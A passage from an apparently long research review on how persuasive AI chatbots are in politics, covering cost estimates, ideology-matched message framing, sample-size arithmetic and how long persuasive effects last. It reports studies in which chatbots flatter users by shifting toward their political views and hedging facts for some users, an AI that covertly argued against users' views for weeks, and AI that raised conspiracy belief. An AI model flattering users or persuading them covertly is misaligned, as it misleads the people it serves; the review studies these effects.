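In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuasion, accounting for whether people read a message at all. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, comparing chatbots based on Anthropic's Claude with videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. Telling people that they were talking to an AI made no detectable difference, which suggests that disclosure rules in states such as California may not make chatbots less persuasive to people who do talk to them.

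The researchers then estimated the cost of changing one person's view:

Cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their view

The researchers assumed that 5% of people who talked to a chatbot would change their view, based on the effect that remained at a follow-up survey.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
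|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited by Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited from a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

The chatbots look cheaper than advertisements only because of an assumption that favours them. Chen and colleagues assumed that a real advertisement keeps 1% of the effect it has in a survey, where people have to watch it, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 experts. The median answer, 14%, would cut the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per persuaded person. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded person. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect,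 partly because people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did.

The estimates also treat a change of view on one policy as a changed vote. The 5% comes from a question about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. A person can change her mind about that and still vote for the same party.

The finding about exposure depends less on these assumptions. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is close to the rate for campaign texts. If 5% of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had changed a vote, that would have been 500 votes from more than a million people contacted.

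At such low rates, getting more people to start a conversation matters more than improving the argument. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal data made chatbot conversations about 5% more persuasive. A campaign could get the same benefit by raising the share of voters who talk to its chatbot from 1% to 1.05%, provided the extra people were equally persuadable. A matched opening text might raise that share, but attitude experiments don't measure this effect.

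### Chatbots that match their users without a persuader

People come to general-purpose chatbots with questions, so these chatbots don't depend on voters replying to a campaign's messages. Polling described in Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) found that 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for Democrats, so it has a stake in the subject, but even a smaller share would be far above the 1% who answer campaign texts at any length.

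Chatbots may adapt their answers to a user's politics even when nobody has asked them to persuade. For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to simulate five kinds of American user, from the far left to the far right. These users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with xAI's Grok, hinting at their ideology only through their opinions. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. They also recommended different news sources to different users.

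After each conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT factual questions. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a plain "no" in about 60% to 70% of answers to far-right users and more than 85% of answers to centrists and liberals. The other answers tended to mention "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. But ChatGPT denied that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, whatever the user's politics.

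The 60% to 90% figure probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. The simulated users had instructions to argue for their side and win the chatbot over, which goes further than hinting at their politics. They also judged when the chatbot had agreed. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, since real people express their politics less clearly.

La Banca (2026) also reports that researchers at a Brazilian university found that models with information about a user's political views tend to mirror them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) attributes such behaviour to training, in which human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. The mirroring finding seems to conflict with an analysis by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, reported by the news site Hvylya. That analysis found that chatbots draw people with extreme views towards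 the centre, even after accounting for the tendency to agree with users. Both findings could be right, because a chatbot can move towards a far-right user's position and still be more moderate than the user.

The audit shows that content can match a user's ideology without a campaign, a profile or any intention to persuade. But a chatbot that starts agreeing with its user has changed its position as well as its framing, so much of this content is not ideology-matched framing.

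The audit's users were also language models, so it did not measure any change in human readers. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, models an AI that aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well served, and so tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. The model predicts that users who expect this can correct for the tilt but still learn less. Users who don't expect it mistake agreement for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. If that is right, unprompted matching would mostly confirm people's existing views rather than win them over to new ones.

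### Is the influence missing, or just hard to see?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading a willing listener, so strong results in paid experiments may mean little influence outside them. The response rates for campaign texts and Chen and colleagues' advertisements support this argument.

Others reply that the influence could be real but go undetected for some time. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, it may take until at least 2027 to learn which uses of AI mattered most in the 2026 midterms. Firms that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients are reluctant to say publicly that they use it, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react.

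The effect on votes would also probably be too small to detect in a field experiment of any realistic size, even if the conversations worked exactly as they do in surveys. Suppose 1% of the voters who receive a text talk to the AI, and the conversation changes the vote of 5% of those. Averaged over everyone who received a text, the effect is 0.05 percentage points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting it would take about 16 million voters in each group.

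This explains why evidence might be missing, but it is no reason to think the influence is large. In the same example, the campaign gains 5 votes for every 10,000 people it texts, which would matter only in a very close race.

Testing the frame is more practical than testing the whole campaign. A texting firm could wait until a voter replies, then randomly assign the AI to argue from liberal or conservative values. Assigning the frame after the reply would keep a platform's software and the voter's decision to answer from biasing the comparison. With 30,000 conversations split equally, the firm could detect an effect of about 1.6 percentage points from matching the frame to the voter's ideology, if everyone answered a yes-or-no question at the end. But many people would stop replying before then, perhaps more of them after a mismatched argument, so the firm would also need to survey those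 who dropped out.

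## Which readers and issues show an effect

A match effect can exist only if the same message persuades some people more than others. Variation in the size of an effect across people, issues or messages is called heterogeneity.

The invented crossed experiment from earlier shows the connection. Suppose that liberals who read nothing average 52 and conservatives who read nothing average 48. The four averages in that example then give these persuasive effects:

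| Frame | Effect on liberals | Effect on conservatives | Advantage on its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Conservative | +4 | +8 | +4 |

The match effect is 4 points, the average of the last column. If liberals and conservatives responded equally to each frame, that column would contain only zeros. Evidence about how differently the two groups respond to political messages is therefore relevant to matching, even when nobody designed the messages to match either group.

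### Do the two sides respond differently?

Coppock's main example is an experiment he ran with two colleagues. Some participants read a newspaper article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, proposing a flat income tax of 14.5%. All participants then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. The table shows the article's effects as Coppock reports them. The confidence intervals for the differences are calculated from his standard errors.

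| Participants | Republicans | Democrats | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 | 0.59 (0.10 to 1.08) |
| 518 policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | 0.23 (−0.40 to 0.86) |

Both parties moved towards the flat tax in both samples, although their control groups were more than a point apart among the online workers and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. Coppock takes this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion. He concedes that the strong form of his claim, that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, is easy to disprove. None of the experiments in his book contradicts the weak form, that messages don't push anyone in the opposite direction.

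The weak form still allows matching to have a sizable effect. Among the online workers, the article moved Republicans twice as far as Democrats. If another article moved Democrats 0.59 points further than Republicans, the pair would have a match effect of 0.59 points, or about a tenth of the scale's range. That is close to what Feinberg and Willer found with their reframed articles. Coppock calls such differences mild, but they might matter to a campaign that could double its effect on half its audience.

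However, the article doesn't show that a frame can produce a difference this large. It identified Paul as a Republican, and he defended the tax mainly on grounds of fairness, so Republicans may have responded to the author or the policy. Coppock's theory also excludes party cues, because they can move the two sides in opposite directions. If a matched frame works mainly by hinting at the writer's party, Coppock's evidence has little bearing on it.

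*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages in an experiment with 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. The researchers note that this is inconsistent with theories that predict different effects for targeted messages. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus, which give conservatives and liberals the same reason to change their minds, did most to convince people that the world has warmed.

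### Choosing among messages that have already been tested

Campaigns can exploit differences between groups without knowing what causes them. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this in a study described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 Americans watched one of many video advertisements or received only basic information about a policy. The videos promoted either an immigration bill (the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021) or a universal basic income. The researchers then used the results to train a model to predict which video would work best on each kind of person.

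In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the video that had done best overall, a video chosen at random, or the one the model had chosen for them. A control group again received only the basic information. Choosing a video by a single attribute, such as party, was about 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best video. Using up to four attributes was no more persuasive than using one. Each added attribute splits the test data into smaller groups, so the model may have had too little data to learn which video suited each combination of attributes.

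A 70% advantage implies that people responded very differently to the same videos. With two equal-sized groups and two equally effective videos, one suited to each group, targeting would beat a single video by 70% only if each video moved its own group almost six times as far as the other group. That contrast is much bigger than the one between Republicans and Democrats in Coppock's experiment.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the effects were small. For example, raising an effect from 1 point to 1.7 is a 70% improvement, but the 0.7-point difference would be tiny compared with the gap between the parties. The 70% figure also describes one favourable setting. The advantage varied substantially between the two policies, and MIT News reports that it was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

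Choosing a tested video also differs from asking a language model to write a new message. The selection model used data on how similar people had responded to each video, so it did not depend on assumptions about what conservatives value. It could have sent conservatives a video full of liberal arguments if that video had worked best on them, or sent everyone the best overall video if the data showed no useful differences between groups. A language model that writes a conservative case for a carbon tax relies on assumptions about conservatives, and the message's effect is unknown until someone tests it.

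Videos can also differ in their speakers, pictures and facts, so differences in values may not have produced the gain. But a campaign could combine the two methods by having a language model write dozens of messages in different frames and then testing which ones suit which readers.

The main obstacle is the amount of data. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 advertising experiments by 51 American campaigns. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, or roughly 3,400 people per experiment. Tappin and colleagues had more than three times as many people for each policy. An ordinary campaign test might be large enough to identify a good advertisement but too small to show which voters should see it.

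### A climate message for everybody

Targeting based on data can still do worse than a broad appeal. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, first showed each member of a representative sample of British adults four pairs of climate messages and asked which message in each pair they preferred. The messages combined randomly chosen parts, including a positive or negative opening, a benefit such as jobs or energy security, and pledges such as bans, taxes or tax incentives.

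The researchers combined the most popular parts into one message for everybody. It opened positively, stressed energy security, and promised tax incentives and investment in new technology. They also trained a model to predict which combinations each person would like or dislike. In a separate sample, they compared individually targeted messages based on these predictions with the general message and a control group.

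The message written for everybody raised support for net zero policies to 52%, from 42% in the control group. The targeted messages did better than that one only among people who already supported climate action. Messages that the model predicted people would dislike lowered support by more than the messages it predicted they would like raised it. Sorace and colleagues conclude that such targeting is more useful for turning people against a policy than for winning them over.

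This evidence is useful on targeting but weak on framing, because a person who disliked bans might see a message offering tax incentives instead, which changes the policy as well as the reasons for it. The first experiment also measured preferences, so the model may have been good at predicting what people would choose but worse at predicting what would change their minds.

### The cost of a wrong guess

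A campaign that relies on party labels will often misjudge what its readers value. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested climate messages in three experiments with 3,455 participants. Two were preregistered and used politically balanced samples that resembled the American population. The researchers measured each person's top moral value instead of assuming that conservatives care most about purity.

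Care was the top value for most people on both sides. Messages matched to a person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern about climate change and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Sending every conservative a purity message would therefore mismatch most of them, whereas a writer who appeals to care would match most people on both sides without collecting any data.

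Whether matching pays therefore depends on how often the writer guesses correctly. Suppose that a correctly matched message gains 2 points over a generic one and a wrongly matched message loses 3. If p is the share of correct guesses:

Average gain over generic = 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

| Share of correct guesses | Average gain over generic (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 80% | +1 |
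| 100% | +2 |

The writer has to be right more than 60% of the time to beat the generic message. Being right 80% of the time achieves only half of the possible gain. In general, the break-even share is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

A campaign that knows someone's party can still guess wrong about which values matter most to them. If 90% of the people on a campaign's list of conservatives really are conservative, but only half of those conservatives value loyalty most, then a loyalty message fits about half of the list. The campaign would do better with the generic message.

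A campaign can improve on this by matching only when it is confident. Suppose it can guess correctly for 90% of readers who have posted about their values online, but for only 50% of everyone else. If the first group makes up 40% of the audience, sending matched messages to everybody gains an average of 0.3 points, while sending them only to the first group and the generic message to the rest gains 0.6.

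Guessing a reader's ideology wrong can reduce persuasion much more than guessing it right increases it. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) had 1,101 Americans read one of three advertisements for a fictional charity that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations with the police. The liberal version promised services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promised neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version promised programmes designed with community leaders.

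The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the advertisements changed attitudes towards the charity. Readers labelled "moderate" are one point from either end of a seven-point ideology scale. The figures for conservatives and the break-even shares are calculated from the published results.

| Readers | Matched minus neutral | Mismatched minus neutral | Correct guesses needed to break even |
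|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate liberals | +0.07 | −1.05 | 94% |
| Moderate conservatives | +0.07 | −0.60 | 89% |

Only strong liberals and strong conservatives responded significantly better to the version written for their side. People in the middle of the scale liked both political versions less than the neutral one.

These losses probably overstate the risk of a mismatched frame, because the advertisements described the charity's goals in openly political terms and the three charities had different plans. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect smaller losses from moral reframing, since most conservatives also value fairness and most liberals feel some loyalty. A fairness argument may not be the best one for conservatives, but it seldom conflicts with their beliefs.

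A wrongly tailored message can also persuade less than a neutral one without causing the backlash that Coppock doubts. Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly tailored messages, for example, did worse than generic ones but still moved readers in the intended direction. A wrong guess contradicts Coppock's weak claim only if it leaves readers less supportive than people who read nothing. If correctly tailored messages also persuade less than generic ones, as Hackenburg and Margetts's estimate suggests, even perfect guesses would not make tailoring worthwhile.

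### Why differences between groups are hard to establish

Researchers often report that a message worked on one group and not on another. Such findings need far more data than an overall effect does. Suppose that half of the people in an experiment are liberals and half are conservatives. The effect on each side is based on half the sample, so its variance is twice that of the overall effect. Subtracting one side's effect from the other's adds the two variances together, which makes the variance of the difference four times as large:

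n per group = 4 × 15.7 × variance ÷ (difference between the two effects)²

With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, the numbers grow quickly.

| What the researcher wants to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| A 2-point overall effect | 2,450 |
| A 2-point difference between the effects on liberals and conservatives | 9,800 |
| A 1-point difference between those effects | 39,000 |

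A crossed design largely avoids this problem when it estimates the match effect, because it compares all matched readers with all mismatched ones. The problem returns when the researcher asks whether matching increases persuasion more for conservatives than for liberals, or more on immigration than on vaccines.

Smaller studies can also exaggerate the differences they find. Each group in the partisan role-play experiment had only about 275 people from each party. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error for comparing two messages within one party is about 4 points. If the true gain from matching among Republicans were 1 point, it would be statistically significant only if chance raised the estimate to at least four times that size.

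Dividing readers into groups also increases the number of tests, and so the risk that one shows an effect by chance. Five traits and four issues already allow 20 comparisons.

According to a third-party summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, 12 of 90 tests for differences between the parties were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce four or five, so some of the differences are probably real. But 26 of 90 tests for differences by prior concern about climate change were significant, and people who were already concerned tended to respond more. Prior concern was therefore a better predictor of response than party.

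That finding also conflicts with Feinberg and Willer's suggestion that supporters of a policy have little room to increase their support. Ceiling effects can still create a false difference when support is very high. Suppose a message would raise everyone's support for a carbon tax by 10 points, but liberals already average 95 out of 100. Their average can rise by only 5 points, so the message will seem to work twice as well on conservatives. The reverse happens when a critical message can't lower opponents' answers much because they are already near zero.

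Coppock points out that in a very large sample even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and recommends looking at its size and precision instead. A campaign also can't use simulated readers to avoid needing a large sample, since the simulated readers in Feroz and Kunst's experiments wrongly predicted which people would respond most.

### Which patterns have appeared more than once

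The table compares four patterns from experiments on political messages.

| Pattern | Studies that support it | Studies that point the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched messages do worse than generic or neutral ones | Hackenburg and Margetts; Behl and Zarbock; Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | None found a significant advantage for mismatched messages |
| Matching to a person's measured values helps | Reinero and colleagues; Jansson and Strimling | *Green and Good?*; Hopkins and colleagues |
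| A mismatch harms persuasion more among conservatives than among liberals | Reinero and colleagues | Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues; Jansson and Strimling |
| Matching works better for right-leaning positions | The partisan role-play experiment | No direct repetition |

The most consistent of these effects is that mismatched messages work less well. This appeared with messages written by people and by GPT-4, in the United States and Germany. *Green and Good?* (2024), a preregistered experiment that tested five moral frames for climate messages on 715 American adults, adds some support. Matching the frame to a person's values did not make messages seem more effective or increase support for climate policies, but a mismatch did make messages seem less effective.

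The evidence on measured values is mixed. Reinero and colleagues and *Green and Good?* both studied climate messages for Americans, so topic and country can't explain why only Reinero and colleagues found a benefit. That benefit was modest, and an experiment with 715 people could easily miss one of that size. The experiment by Hopkins and colleagues is less directly comparable because it concerned a factual belief about election fraud.

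Researchers have had more success replicating the effect of a particular frame than showing that it works especially well on conservatives. One example is Feinberg and Willer's appeal to purity on the environment. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. In one, participants read an appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred, then wrote about the idea. This intervention was among the most effective in the whole sample and had positive effects among Republicans.

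In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, the purity message also produced the largest rise in concern about climate change, about 2.5 points. These results suggest that purity is a good frame for climate messages, but they give campaigns little reason to reserve it for conservatives. Goldwert and colleagues tested a version that combined purity with patriotism and a writing task, so purity may not explain all of that version's effect.

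*Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?*, a Norwegian experiment with 3,868 people, found a clearer effect of matching, but only on how people judged the message. People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity tended to disagree with every climate appeal except one, which stressed national interests and respect for local communities. None of the appeals changed readers' broader attitudes to climate change.

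The evidence for differences between issues is the weakest. GPT-4's correctly tailored messages about NATO persuaded readers more than wrongly tailored ones, and GPT-4o's matched messages about party bans in Germany persuaded readers more than mismatched ones. No other experiment has repeated either comparison. On immigration, neither the role-play experiment nor the one by Argyle and colleagues found a clear gain over generic messages.

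## How long an effect lasts

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the message, but a campaign that argues for a carbon tax in September needs the effect to last until people vote in November. The follow-ups described below test whether AI persuasion lasts by comparing it with a control group or with persuasion for the other side. None of them compares matched with generic messages, so they don't directly test whether a matched message keeps its advantage over a generic one.

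Retention is the share of an immediate effect still present at a later measurement. We can't use the average retention for AI messages to work out how long the gain from matching lasts, because the effects of matched and generic messages may fade at different rates. For example, if a matched message raises support for the tax by 6 points and a generic one by 5, the initial gain from matching is 1 point, but it could later grow or shrink depending on how fast each effect fades.

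| Retention after matched message | Retention after generic message | Effects a month later | Gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.4 and 2.0 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 3.0 and 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 30% | 40% | 1.8 and 2.0 | −0.2 |

A gain from matching could also appear later. If both messages raised support by 5 points at first, the retention rates in the middle row would leave the matched message half a point ahead. So an experiment that finds no immediate gain can't rule out a later one.

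### Conversations and short messages after a month

In the first of their British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned participants again after one month. Some had talked to GPT-4o, some had read a 200-word message it wrote, and a control group had done neither. The table shows the persuasive effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Treatment | Immediately | One month later | Retention |
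|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation on one of ten issues | 8.80 (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Conversation on a wider set of issues | 8.99 (8.42 to 9.55) | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Short message on one of the ten issues | 6.05 (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

AI persuasion can therefore last a month, even after a single short text. The retention figures are less precise than the effect estimates. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts retention at 24% to 48% for the conversation in the top row and 23% to 76% for the short message.

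The conversation was 2.75 points ahead of the short message on the same issues at first, and 0.17 points ahead a month later. A direct test confirmed that the lead had shrunk (p = 0.019), although it could still have been as large as about 2 points. This is the closest parallel to matching, because it shows that something can make a message more persuasive at first but add almost nothing after a month. The parallel is loose because a conversation supplies many extra facts, which people may forget, while matching changes the values that a message appeals to.

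These results cover only people who answered both surveys, so they could mislead if those who dropped out kept more or less of the effect than those who stayed. They also combine personalised and generic conversations. The researchers gave GPT-4o the initial attitudes and reasons of randomly chosen participants, so their data could show whether that information made a lasting difference. But personalisation added very little across their experiments, so there was hardly any advantage that could last.

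### American voters after a month

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, but report a follow-up only for the American experiment. About 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates. The conversations left the two groups about 3 points apart.

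More than a month later, the researchers contacted the participants again. About 16% did not return, and there was no sign that the return rate depended on which candidate the AI had supported. The researchers estimated retention in three ways:

- They compared each person's change after the conversation with that person's change at the follow-up, which gave 34% (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%).
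- They repeated this on the assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original opinion, which gave 25% (17% to 33%).
- They compared the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, which gave 26%, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The first two estimates have narrow intervals, but they depend on differences between individuals that the researchers did not randomly assign. They can also show retention where nobody was persuaded, because people's answers vary by chance. Suppose a voter's real preference is always 40, but she answers 36 before the conversation, 40 just after it and 40 a month later. The method would count this as a 4-point change that lasted in full. If every answer were a stable opinion plus independent random error, the method would show retention of about 50% even if the conversations had no effect.

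Lin and colleagues argue that other influences are unlikely to have intervened in the roughly eight minutes between the first two answers. This argument doesn't address random error, and neither do their simulations, which treat the whole change between those answers as an effect of the conversation. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem, but the experiment was too small for that comparison to be precise.

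The estimates of how long the effects on voting intentions lasted are imprecise. The pro-Harris AI initially raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump AI, and the difference was still 3.0 points at the follow-up. The corresponding difference for Trump fell from 2.2 points to zero. But each follow-up estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain why the effect seemed to last for Harris but not for Trump.

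A follow-up in Poland would have been more useful for studying matching, because some of the 2,118 participants there talked to a non-personalised version of the AI. Removing the personalisation made no detectable difference to the AI's immediate effect on vote choice, but a difference might have appeared later.

### Beliefs, confidence and later corrections

Lin and colleagues' assumption about people who did not return comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which reported a lasting fall in belief. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and good evidence against them may be hard to forget or explain away. Support for a candidate or a carbon tax also depends on people's values, so a change in it may not last as long.

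How long an effect lasts also depends on what people hear next. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, depending on its instructions. A later correction reversed the increases. A reader persuaded by a patriotic case for a carbon tax could similarly change her mind again after hearing a good reply.

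People can also become less sure of a position without giving it up. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalised conversations about issues such as housing and immigration reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days. There was no evidence that conversations meant to strengthen people's views did so. If the same is true of single messages, sending liberals a fairness argument for a tax they already support may not strengthen their support, even briefly.

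### Why repetition may not add up

A campaign could respond to fading by sending more messages. Suppose that each monthly message gains 1 point over a generic one and that 40% of any gain survives each month. After the second message, the gain is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 points, and after the third it is 1.56. It approaches a limit:

Long-run gain = gain from one message ÷ (1 − retention) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67 points

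Expecting small effects to build up assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, and a long experiment gives reason for caution about that. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

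| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Part of the gap may come from timing, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But if only 40% of that effect had remained, it would have been 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the covert effect. Fading at the rate seen in the British experiments would therefore not explain the whole gap.

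The experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition, because no participant received eight weeks of open persuasion. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the topic to come up, so it may have had few chances to argue. The experiment is therefore a better guide to ordinary chatbot use than to a campaign that sends a leaflet every week. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result also means that a campaign can't estimate the value of eight weeks of matched messages by multiplying the effect of one.

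### Would a matched message last longer?

The effect of a matched argument could plausibly last longer than that of an unmatched one, though there are also plausible reasons to expect otherwise. A matched argument connects a new opinion to a value that the reader already holds and is likely to keep. For example, a conservative who reads a case for a carbon tax based on national independence may forget how much fuel her country imports but remember that the tax is linked to protecting her country. Thinking about national independence may also remind her of the tax.

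The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion, adds another reason. It predicts that changes in attitude last longer when people think carefully about an argument than when they rely on a quick impression, such as liking the speaker. An appeal to readers' own values could make the argument seem more relevant and encourage them to think it through.

But matched framing could also persuade through a quick impression, such as a sense that the text is familiar or that its author is conservative, and that effect could fade within days. A reader who was persuaded because the sender seemed conservative might also learn that it was a liberal campaign, and she would then have little reason to keep her new opinion.

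A reader's own political side may also answer the argument in the same moral terms. A conservative who accepts that a tax protects her country may soon hear a conservative politician say that it gives foreign factories an advantage. Liberals who read a patriotic argument may be less likely to hear that reply.

Existing experiments have not established which of these effects is stronger. Argyle and colleagues found no clear immediate gain from customisation or from interaction designed to encourage careful thought, but an effect can last longer without being larger at first. Lin and colleagues asked voters what they remembered of their conversations. They found no significant link between remembering something and whether a change in candidate preference lasted, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong link.

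Two experiments described earlier checked for effects a week later. The effect of Kaplan and colleagues' loyalty video about masks was still detectable, but most effects of Crabtree and colleagues' canvassing chatbot were not. Neither tested whether a matched message faded faster than a generic one.

### How to build a follow-up

A study could measure how long an effect lasts by randomly assigning people to matched, mismatched, generic and control groups, then contacting all of them again later. The control group is needed because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the message. If petrol prices rise and everyone's support for a carbon tax falls by 3 points, the matched group's support will fall even if the message's effect has not faded.

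Researchers also need to check for uneven dropout between the groups. Suppose 1,000 conservatives read a matched message and 1,000 read a mismatched one, and both groups would average 50 at the follow-up. If 100 people in the mismatched group, with an average of 20, ignore the second survey, the other 900 will average 53.3. The mismatched message will then seem 3.3 points better. A useful check is to assume that the missing people returned to their original opinions, but this does not remove the bias if they actually moved against the message.

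The follow-up should use the same question wording and answer scale, because a change in either could look like fading. Measuring opinions more than once, for example after a week and after a month, would help because a single measurement can't show whether an effect dropped quickly and then levelled off or declined steadily.

Shielding participants from later persuasion is harder. Random assignment evens out exposure to news and advertising across the groups on average, but a heavy campaign can still hide a small effect. Lin and colleagues' participants lived through a month of a presidential campaign between surveys, so a lasting effect would be easier to detect on a less prominent issue.

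Debriefing participants can also distort follow-up results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues debriefed people straight after the experiment, which may have weakened the effects measured a month later. If a debriefing corrects the message's claims, the follow-up partly measures the effect of that correction. If the messages are accurate and an ethics committee agrees, researchers could postpone the full debriefing until after the last survey.

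The greatest obstacle is the number of participants needed. In the sample-size formula given earlier, that number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If a 2-point gain shrinks to 0.8 points, or 40% of its original size, detecting it takes (2 ÷ 0.8)² = 6.25 times as many people. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and no measurement before the message.

| Retention of a 2-point gain | Points remaining | People needed per group |
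|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2,450 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 9,800 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 15,300 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 39,000 |

Lin and colleagues illustrate the same problem with simulations of 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and retention. A simple comparison of the groups detected the immediate effect in 83% of the combinations but the follow-up effect in only 41%.

Asking people about the issue before they see the message reduces the number of people needed, though by less than it does for an immediate effect, because opinions drift over a month. If the first answer and the follow-up correlate at 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.8 points takes about 5,500 people per group. At a correlation of 0.7, it takes about 7,800. If 16% fail to return, as in the American voter experiment, researchers would have to start with about 9,300 per group to end up with 7,800.

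Those figures assume an initial gain of 2 points. If the gain is only 0.43 points, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for personalisation, 40% retention would leave 0.17 points. A study would need about 120,000 people per group to detect that, even with the higher correlation and no dropout.
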